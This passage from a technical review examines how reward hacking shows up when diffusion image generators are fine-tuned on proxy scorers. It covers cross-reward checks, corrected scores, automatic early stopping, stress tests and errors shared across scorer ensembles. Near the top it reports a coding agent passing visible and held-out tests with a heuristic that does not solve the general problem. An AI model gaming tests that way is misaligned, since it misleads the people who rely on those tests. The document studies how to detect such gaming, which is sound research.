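The developer must not use the held-out scorer, HPSv3, to make other decisions either. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest HPSv3 score out of ten, some of its lead is luck, so the score will overstate its quality. Choosing $k$, the threshold or the auxiliary scorers by their effect on HPSv3 has the same problem. A developer who wants to make such choices automatically needs two held-out scorers, one for choosing and one for the final result.

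A held-out scorer can't replace the labels. EvilGenie's held-out tests, which are a close equivalent, are never shown to the agents and catch most cheating. But in three cases Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent running Sonnet 4, exploited a heuristic that passed both the visible and held-out tests without solving the general problem. The shortcut worked on both sets because the test cases were badly distributed.

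### Comparing scores over a whole run

GARDO's "unseen" scores are an earlier measure, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in systematic form as cross-reward generalisation in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and then scored its images with rewards not used in training. If the training reward goes up while the others go down, the generator is probably exploiting the training reward. They presented this as the first large-scale quantitative evaluation of the problem in image generators, where earlier work had relied mostly on early stopping and KL penalties, with little statistical evidence of how well either worked.

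Cross-reward generalisation says something about a generator, or a checkpoint of it, and nothing about which images are responsible. It also leaves the developer with several numbers that may disagree. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, combine them into one. GDRO is a training method that learns from groups of images generated in advance, and its inventors wanted a fair way to compare it with Flow-GRPO. Their corrected score is

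$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u}-3) + 0.2$$

where $r$ is the average proxy reward and $\hat{u}$ is the average of three scores from UnifiedReward, on a scale of 1 to 5: match with the prompt, coherence and style. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to read. If a generator gains proxy reward but its images get worse, $\hat{u}$ falls and takes the corrected score with it.

They also had 21 people look at 20 sets of images from the text-recognition task and choose the best of four in each set. The models started from FLUX.1-dev:

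| Model | Text accuracy | $\hat{u}$ | Corrected score | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 3.43 | 0.449 | 33.1% |
| GDRO, 300 steps | 0.87 | 3.42 | 0.570 | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.40 | 0.548 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 3.29 | 0.481 | 8.1% |

(The rest of the votes were ties. From the published components, GDRO's corrected score should be 0.565, but this doesn't change the order.)

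The votes show that two models with the same text accuracy can differ greatly in quality, and that Flow-GRPO's images had become much worse by step 400. On text accuracy, 83 percent of the votes were ties, so people mostly could not tell the three tuned models apart. One reason is that the text-recognition program gave low scores to slanted lettering that people could read easily. Flow-GRPO learned to straighten and enlarge the letters, which raised the reward but crowded out everything else in the image.

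However, the corrected score is an unreliable measure of hacking. At step 160, people chose Flow-GRPO's images for quality about half as often as the untuned model's, but Flow-GRPO's corrected score was well above the untuned model's because the gain in text accuracy outweighed the small drop in $\hat{u}$. The corrected score may be a sensible way to judge which model is more useful overall, but it doesn't show whether quality has fallen.

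The ranking of checkpoints also depends on the 3 subtracted in the formula, which Wang and colleagues chose because $\hat{u}$ mostly falls between 3 and 4. If they had subtracted 1, the bottom of UnifiedReward's scale, the 400-step model would have scored higher than the 160-step one, and the peak that they take as the start of reward hacking would have come later or not at all. Subtracting about 2.2 would give these two checkpoints equal scores. For the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints they report on GenEval, the break-even value is about 2.7.

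On GenEval, Wang and colleagues left the prompt-matching score out of $\hat{u}$ because it kept rising as the images lost detail. They explain convincingly that GenEval prompts name only a few objects and their attributes, so an image can lose its whole background and still match. But a developer who drops every score that doesn't fall during hacking will end up with a measure that confirms what they already believed. It would be better to choose the scores on one run and test them on another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UnifiedReward reflects only the trend and can't measure precisely how far hacking has gone. A simpler practice is to plot $r$ and each quality score separately, and let whoever will use the model decide how to trade them off.

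### Stopping a run automatically

A developer can also stop training automatically when a held-out score falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for doing this at companies that train many customers' language models on shared GPUs. The software evaluates each model at regular intervals on a measure that training doesn't maximise. If the score falls twice in a row, the software stops the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

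Tests of the rule used simulated training curves. In the main test, 80 percent of the 200 jobs trained a language model on a learned reward. In 60 percent of those, the held-out score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through training and then fell, which counted as reward hacking. In the others it kept rising, apart from noise.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
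| Stop after two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every reward-trained job at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The last rule uses no information about quality, and its precision of 57 percent is just the share of those jobs that were hacking. When Zhang and colleagues raised the intended share from 20 to 80 percent, this rule's precision rose from 20 to 78 percent, while EvalStop's stayed between 89 and 99 percent. The precision of random flags on images would also rise with the share of hacked images, so a published precision means little unless that share is published too.

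The false-positive rates need a similar check. A rule that stops every reward-trained job should stop 100 percent of the healthy ones, but the published figure is 64.5 percent. That figure makes sense only if the healthy jobs also include the other 20 percent of the workload, which used training methods that this rule never stops. Among healthy reward-trained jobs alone, EvalStop's false-positive rate would be a little over 2 percent instead of 1.5, which is still very low. Easy negatives can make any detector look better, so a developer who tests image flags on a set full of obviously clean images will also get a misleadingly low false-positive rate.

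The simulation also makes detection easy because it is built so that hacking always lowers the held-out score, and EvalStop looks for that drop. Only noise can cause a mistake. At the highest noise level tested, 0.12, precision was 81 percent and recall was 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues list the synthetic curves as a limitation and say that tests on real training records are the main thing missing.

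Real image runs often level off, which the simulated healthy runs never do. If quality is constant and the measurements vary independently, six evaluations will include two declines in a row about 51 percent of the time. EvalStop would stop about half of these runs even though quality had not fallen, although this does little harm if the proxy has levelled off as well. To avoid these false stops, the developer can evaluate the same checkpoint several times with different starting noise, measure how much the average score varies, and count only declines clearly larger than that variation.

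Evaluating more often helps the rule react sooner. With evaluations after every 5 percent of training, EvalStop saved 24 percent of the planned computation, compared with 10 percent at the default interval of 15 percent and less than 1 percent at an interval of 30 percent. But with more evaluations, noise is also more likely to produce two declines in a row.

### Stress tests

All the methods so far rely on the generator to produce hacked images. In a stress test, the developer makes them deliberately by changing something that shouldn't affect the score, or that should lower it, and checks how the score changes. The experiments with edited faces, which measured the biases of PickScore and other scorers, were stress tests.

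The evidence that stress tests can detect hacking during training is weaker than it first appears. The January 2026 revision of Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, reports a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent on reinforcement-learning tasks such as video games and simulated robots. The first version, from July 2025, was titled *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* and attributes the same two figures to a set of six detectors that involve no stress test, so the figures can't be evidence for the stress tests, which were added later.

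The detectors don't transfer to images either. One of the six compares the proxy reward with the true reward, and another checks whether the correlation between the two has dropped by more than 0.5. A video game program may have access to the true objective, but nobody has it for images during training.

The way Shihab and colleagues collected their labels is still a useful example. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels and were labelled as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged them. They recognised that this was circular and calculated precision and recall only from the experts' labels. Treating low auxiliary scores as proof that a flagged image is hacked would be circular in the same way.

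A developer could stress-test the image flags using a group of 24 ordinary images of a sign. The developer copies one with perfect lettering, blurs the copy's background and substitutes it for another image in the group. The text-recognition reward should hardly change, but a useful auxiliary scorer should rank the copy below the original. The developer then recomputes $U$ and checks whether the detector flags the copy. Repeating this for 200 prompts gives an estimate of recall for blurred backgrounds before training starts. The developer can also vary the strength of the blur to find how severe it must be before the detector catches it, and do the same with noise, oversaturation and oversized lettering.

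Copies with harmless changes are just as useful. Cropping an image by a few pixels or resaving it at high quality should barely change $U$. If such changes often move an image across the threshold, many of the flags in a real run are probably noise.

Artificial flaws are likely to be easier to detect than the ones a generator learns, because a developer can only plant flaws they have thought of, and training tends to produce flaws that nobody expected. A detector therefore has to pass the test with human labels, as well as catch the planted images, before it is ready.

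## When the proxy and the auxiliary scorers make the same mistake

To see what happens to the disagreement score when the auxiliary scorers make the same mistake as the proxy, split each scorer's output into three parts:

$$\tilde{R}(x) = q(x) + c(x) + u_0(x), \qquad \hat{R}_n(x) = q(x) + c(x) + u_n(x)$$

Here $q$ is the picture's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the scorers share, $u_0$ is the proxy's own error, and $u_n$ is the own error of auxiliary scorer $n$. Subtracting the auxiliary average from the proxy gives

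$$\tilde{R}(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\hat{R}_n(x) = u_0(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}u_n(x)$$

True quality cancels, which is right because a good picture should score well with every scorer, but the shared error cancels too. The algebra isn't exact for $U$, which uses win rates instead of raw scores, but an error that raises a picture by the same number of places in every ranking still leaves its $U$ unchanged.

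In the example of the five signs, if both auxiliary scorers rank image 1 first instead of last, its win rate is 0.8 on all three scorers and its $U$ falls from 0.8 to 0. Images 2 and 3, which have nothing wrong with them, then have the highest $U$ in the group, at 0.2 each. If only one auxiliary scorer makes the mistake, image 1 has a $U$ of 0.4 and still stands out.

### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

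Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics for panels of language-model judges, which score written answers. Nothing in it depends on what the judges score. In their setting, a generator produces several answers to a prompt and the software picks the one with the highest average score. With $J$ judges whose own errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the average's error and the expected disagreement are

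$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where $D$ is the mean squared distance of the judges' scores from their average. The shared error appears only in the first formula. Suppose one panel of four judges has no shared error and own errors with a variance of 4. Its average has an error variance of 1 and its expected disagreement is 3. A second panel has a shared error with a variance of 0.99 and own errors with a variance of 0.04. Its average is exactly as unreliable, but its expected disagreement is 0.03, a hundredth of the first panel's.

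They also prove that no analysis of the scores can recover the shared part without further assumptions. The proof is short. Take any function $h$ that averages zero over the candidate answers, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

Every score stays the same. For pictures, $h$ could be how vivid the colours are compared with the group's average. Either people prefer vivid pictures and the scorers are right, or they don't and every scorer overrates vivid pictures by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, however many scorers there are.

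A developer can get around this only by assuming something about how the errors behave or by using information from outside the panel. CARE, a statistical method for combining judges, relies on such assumptions. When Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each school maths problem, CARE chose a correct answer for 9.2 percent of the prompts, and the plain average did so for 10.0 percent. With 120 test prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

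### How many scorers a panel is worth

If $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of $J$ judges reduces the variance of the average's error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, two judges count as 1.33 independent judges, and four count as 1.6. Adding more judges can never raise the count above 2, because the formula approaches $1/r$ as the number of judges grows.

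In an audit with two small generators, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four reward models from three model families had an effective size of 1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with the other. The panel still overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than a single judge did. With 32 answers to choose from, the average overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 points with the first generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the second. The choices themselves improved less. The gap between the chosen answer and the best available one fell from 1.80 to 1.62 points with the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second.

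The effective size describes an average, whereas $U$ is a difference, so we need a separate calculation to see how well $U$ tracks the proxy's total error, $c + u_0$. Suppose that the scores are on a common scale, that all the scorers' errors have equal variance, and that every pair of scorers, including the proxy, has an error correlation of $r$. The correlation between the proxy's error and its lead over the auxiliary average is then

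$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+1/K}}$$

| Error correlation $r$ | One auxiliary scorer | Two | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Two scorers with $r = 0.25$ do as well as an unlimited number with $r = 0.5$. A developer who can add one more scorer should therefore choose the one whose mistakes are least like the proxy's, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

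### One outside standard is not enough

To measure the judges' errors, a developer has to compare their scores with some standard of true quality, and any such standard has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that if the standard's errors are independent of the judges' errors, they look exactly like a mistake that all the judges share. The developer subtracts the standard's score from each judge's score, so any error in the standard enters every result.

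Errors in the standard can make the judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose four judges and the standard all have independent errors with a variance of 1. Each judge's measured error, which is its score minus the standard's, then has a variance of 2, and each pair of measured errors has a covariance of 1. The measured correlation is 0.5, and the effective number of judges appears to be 1.6 instead of 4. The audit used a single held-out reward model as its standard, so noise in that model could in principle account for most of the drop from four judges to about 1.5. The bias can also go the other way if the standard makes the same mistake as the judges, because subtracting its score removes the shared mistake and the audit misses it.

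With two standards, the developer measures one judge's error against the first and the other judge's error against the second, then multiplies the results and averages over many answers. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the errors of the two standards,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_j - \eta_1)(e_k - \eta_2)\big] = \text{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

provided that $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation where the true variance of the average's error was 0.625, the estimate from two standards stayed within 0.002 of it however noisy the standards were, while the estimate from one rose with the noise.

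Independent scores are hard to get from models. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders, so at least one of them was a poor standard for judging those answers.

For pictures, the natural choice is two people who rate each picture separately. One rater's unusual taste is then noise that the other doesn't share, while tastes common to most people count as part of the picture's true quality. Both raters can still make the same mistake, such as overlooking a sixth finger when they are in a hurry.

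A developer could have two people rate 1,000 pictures from a training run, put all the scores and ratings on a common scale, and compute the covariance between the proxy's errors and those of each auxiliary scorer. If the scorers' errors and the rating noise all have a variance of 1, the estimate will be accurate to within about 0.13, enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero. A formal guarantee takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper bound on how much a panel can overstate quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

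### Evidence from language models

Researchers working on text encountered this problem before the image work began. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several copies of one language model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. The copies started with different random final layers and were trained on different samples of the data. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Labelling the summaries with the most disagreement improved the reward model no more than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

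A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got much better results from a similar ensemble. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Over-optimisation disappeared when these combined scores were used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Under reinforcement learning it shrank, and eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. This is encouraging for GARDO, which also combines disagreement with a KL penalty.

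But the "true" reward in these experiments was a larger reward model, which also supplied the training labels. If that model overrated long answers, the experiments would have counted them as better and could not have identified a shared bias toward them as a mistake.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data instead and reached a less optimistic conclusion. The team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, to separate the effect of varying the pretraining from that of varying the fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, answers chosen with a single large reward model beat the untuned generator's answers 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3 percent, and one with separately pretrained members reached 90 percent.

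Eisenstein and colleagues found that some hacks survived even in the most varied ensemble, because every member rewarded them. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training on the ensemble's average score, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they got shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. The researchers explain that an ensemble's members can all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction once the generator moves far from their training data. They also found more hacking when they used an evaluator that hadn't learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so a held-out scorer with similar training may make a tuned generator look better than it is.

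Using models from different companies doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority of 100 human answers as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of questions, and the best single model on 71.8 percent.

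Kohli also computed an effective number of 5.79 for human annotators on the same questions. The formula implies that their errors have an average correlation below 0.18, regardless of the panel's size, which supports using people as the two outside standards.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors are substantially more correlated when the models are more accurate, or when they share a developer or base architecture. If image scorers behave similarly, replacing a weak auxiliary scorer with a more accurate one could increase the errors it shares with the proxy.

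### What carries over to image scorers

Part of this should apply to images. PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same CLIP network, as noted earlier. According to *ReNO* (2024), HPSv2 and ImageReward both draw on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of what early users typed into Stable Diffusion. ImageReward therefore has a different backbone from HPSv2 and gave its raters different instructions, but the two models' training data overlap. The scorers in GARDO's text-recognition runs probably share fewer errors than two reward models with different random seeds, because a program that compares letters has little in common with a network that predicts visual appeal.

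Direct measurements of the error correlation between image scorers are hard to find. A test by Hong and colleagues with 202 pairs of clean and broken pictures comes close. The Aesthetic scorer rated the broken picture higher in 118 pairs, and ImageReward did so in 62. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 36 pairs, but the published totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 62. Results for each pair would show how many mistakes the two scorers shared.

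The four example pairs in that paper contain shared mistakes. In all four, HPS scored the broken picture higher and the object detector gave both pictures the same score. The prompt-matching model scored three of the pairs as ties and scored the broken picture higher in the fourth. None of the three scorers would have been a useful check on the others for these pairs. Because the pairs are illustrations, they don't show how common shared mistakes are.

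Training curves from the same experiments show that an auxiliary scorer can work for one proxy and fail for another. When Hong and colleagues trained on the object detector or the prompt-matching model, the aesthetic score and the human-preference scores fell. When they trained on HPS, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS, while object placement and the match with the prompt got worse. The aesthetic score could therefore have been used to detect an unreliable reward in the first two runs but not in the third.

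Yuan and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 shares biases with many other public reward models, but their evidence is thin. FLUX.1 Fill trained on HPSv2's choices came first or second in 9 of 12 evaluations by public reward models, but GPT-4's evaluations largely matched those results. GPT-4's evaluations differed from the public models' for BrushNet, but the HPSv2-trained version of BrushNet came first or second in only 4 of the public models' 12 evaluations.

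Other hacks clearly exploit only one scorer. In an example from *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, training on HPSv2.1 raised that score while the other reward scores and the visual quality fell. The training method used there sends the reward's gradient directly into the generator, so it can find fine patterns that affect only one network. GRPO doesn't use the reward's gradient and may depend more on broad features such as colour and lighting, which several scorers reward. If so, shared errors would be a bigger problem for GRPO, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on shared errors.

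### Harmless disagreement

$U$ can also be high when the proxy scores the picture correctly. The difference $u_0 - \frac{1}{K}\sum u_n$ is large if the proxy overrates the picture or if the auxiliary scorers underrate it, and only the first is reward hacking.

Scorers that measure different things often disagree. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of whether a picture shows the right objects, attributes and arrangement. Across eight categories of prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.20 for Aesthetic and from 0.40 to 0.74 for ImageReward. PickScore ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, which fits the description in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) of a score that tracks aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt.

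Suppose the proxy correctly ranks 24 pictures by how well they match the prompt, while the auxiliary scorers rank them by something unrelated. The best-matching picture gets a win rate of 0.96 on the proxy and, on average, 0.48 on the auxiliary scorers. Its expected $U$ is 0.48, even though it is the picture the developer most wants.

The problem is worse when the prompt asks for something unattractive. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or blur. They generated a picture from each original and each rewritten caption, then gave the scorers both pictures and the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model, checked against human ratings, decided which picture fitted the rewritten caption better. In a second test, the prompt described a negative emotion, and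 the scorers had to rank a face with that emotion above an otherwise similar happy one. The table gives the percentage of pairs each scorer ranked correctly.

| Scorer | Unattractive features | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| CLIP | 91.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| PickScore | 85.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 55 | 49 | 77 |
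| HPSv2 (version 2.1 in the first test) | 56.5 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

BLIP and CLIP were not trained on human preferences. ImageReward is built on BLIP but is about 20 points less accurate than BLIP in the first test, so the preference training probably introduced the bias. Scorers built on CLIP and on newer vision-language models have the same bias to different degrees, so a developer can't remove it just by choosing scorers with different backbones.

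In a third test, Guo and colleagues compared 2,928 deliberately rough photographs with clean generated pictures of the same subjects, using prompts that asked for the roughness. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

With a text-recognition proxy, this bias causes false alarms. Suppose a prompt asks for a grainy, faded poster, and half of the 24 pictures are grainy and half are clean, with equally good lettering in both halves. If both auxiliary scorers rank every clean picture above every grainy one, the average $U$ is +0.25 for the grainy pictures and −0.25 for the clean ones. Most of the flags then fall on the grainy pictures, which follow the prompt. GARDO slows learning from those pictures but does not penalize the clean ones, so training may drift towards clean posters.

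When the proxy is a preference model with the same bias, it also ranks the clean posters first, so $U$ averages zero for both kinds while training moves the generator towards pictures that ignore the prompt. Something similar seems to have happened to DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev that other researchers had trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Guo and colleagues asked both generators for faces with particular emotions and used BLIP to measure how well the faces matched. DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, down from 0.51 for the original generator, and 0.61 for happiness, up from 0.50. HPSv3 would be a poor check on this drift, because it ranked the angry face correctly in only 19 percent of pairs. The cause is less certain than the drift, because HPSv2 ranked 70 percent of the anger pairs correctly.

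A developer can reduce the false alarms by having a language model find prompts for something ugly, plain or sad, similar to the applicability check that Ban and colleagues use. The developer could then leave out Aesthetic, which never receives the prompt, and add plain BLIP for those prompts. BLIP can't simply replace the preference models everywhere, because the scores from CLIP, the other scorer without preference training, rose while GenEval training ruined the pictures, and BLIP's might too.

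### Does training wear the detector out?

GARDO's penalty changes which hacks spread, even though it doesn't reward the generator for high auxiliary scores. The penalty on a flagged picture pulls the generator towards the reference model, whatever that does to the Aesthetic score. Suppose two kinds of hacked picture earn the same proxy reward and start out equally common. The auxiliary scorers rank one kind low, so the detector flags it, but they overrate the other kind, which goes unflagged. If each update makes the flagged kind 5 percent more common and the unflagged kind 10 percent more common, the unflagged kind will outnumber the flagged kind about ten to one after 50 updates. The detector will then miss most of the hacked pictures, although neither the scorers nor the threshold has changed. A veto would speed this up because it removes more of the flagged kind's advantage.

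The published GARDO results allow a rough test of whether the generator learned to exploit Aesthetic and ImageReward. If it did, those two scores should recover more than PickScore and HPSv3, which are not used to set the flags. The table shows how much of the quality lost in training without a penalty each method regained, calculated from He and colleagues' reported averages. A value of 100 percent means the score matches the untuned model's. The GARDO columns use the version without diversity weighting.

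| Scorer | Used for flags | GenEval, penalty on every image | GenEval, GARDO | Text, penalty on every image | Text, GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | yes | 130% | 78% | 103% | 90% |
| ImageReward | yes | 240% | 170% | 132% | 118% |
| PickScore | no | 121% | 38% | 109% | 102% |
| HPSv3 | no | 116% | 63% | 112% | 70% |

In the GenEval column for GARDO, both auxiliary scorers (ImageReward and Aesthetic) are ahead of both outside scorers (PickScore and HPSv3), as one would expect if the generator had learned to satisfy the auxiliary ones. But ImageReward is also far ahead under the uniform penalty, which applies to every image and uses no auxiliary scorers. This is probably mainly because ImageReward gives more weight to how well an image matches its prompt, which GenEval training improves. Aesthetic leads HPSv3 by about the same margin under both methods on GenEval. On text recognition,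 Aesthetic trails HPSv3 under the uniform penalty and leads it under GARDO, but PickScore is ahead of Aesthetic under both. These are single runs with small differences, and they don't clearly show that the generator learned to satisfy the auxiliary scorers.

The longer text-recognition run is mild evidence against the generator learning to exploit the auxiliary scorers. Between steps 600 and 1,400 of full GARDO training, Aesthetic fell from 5.07 to 5.02 and ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87, while PickScore and HPSv3 also fell. If the generator had been learning to exploit Aesthetic and ImageReward, those two scores should have held up as the others declined.

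In experiments with language models, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning progressed, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had been pretrained separately. Maximising one scorer can therefore increase the disagreement that $U$ relies on. But when they trained on the average reward of the whole ensemble, the language models still produced more of the lists and long summaries that every reward model favoured. GARDO lies between these cases because it maximises one scorer and uses the others only to decide where to apply the penalty.

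Afrin and Shihab show that when the software picks the best of $N$ candidates, the average score overstates that candidate's quality, in expectation, by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$, apart from a constant offset for each prompt. Here $v$ measures the spread of the average's error. The bound grows slowly, rising by only 78 percent when $N$ goes from 24 to 24,000. But the result assumes that the spread of the errors stays within the same limit as the search proceeds, which Afrin and Shihab say can fail when training changes the generator.

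A developer can test for this effect by having people label pictures from early and late in a run, then comparing the detector's recall on the two sets. A fall in recall while the auxiliary scores stay high would suggest that the auxiliary scorers overrate the remaining hacks. Hacked pictures also lower each other's $U$ as they become more common, so the comparison should use stages with similar shares of hacked pictures, or win rates against stored pictures from the untuned model. If recall has fallen, the developer can switch to auxiliary scorers that rank the late hacked pictures low. Drawing two scorers at random from a larger pool at each step might delay the problem, because a hack would have to score well on most of the pool to avoid being flagged, but it wouldn't help with errors the whole pool shares.
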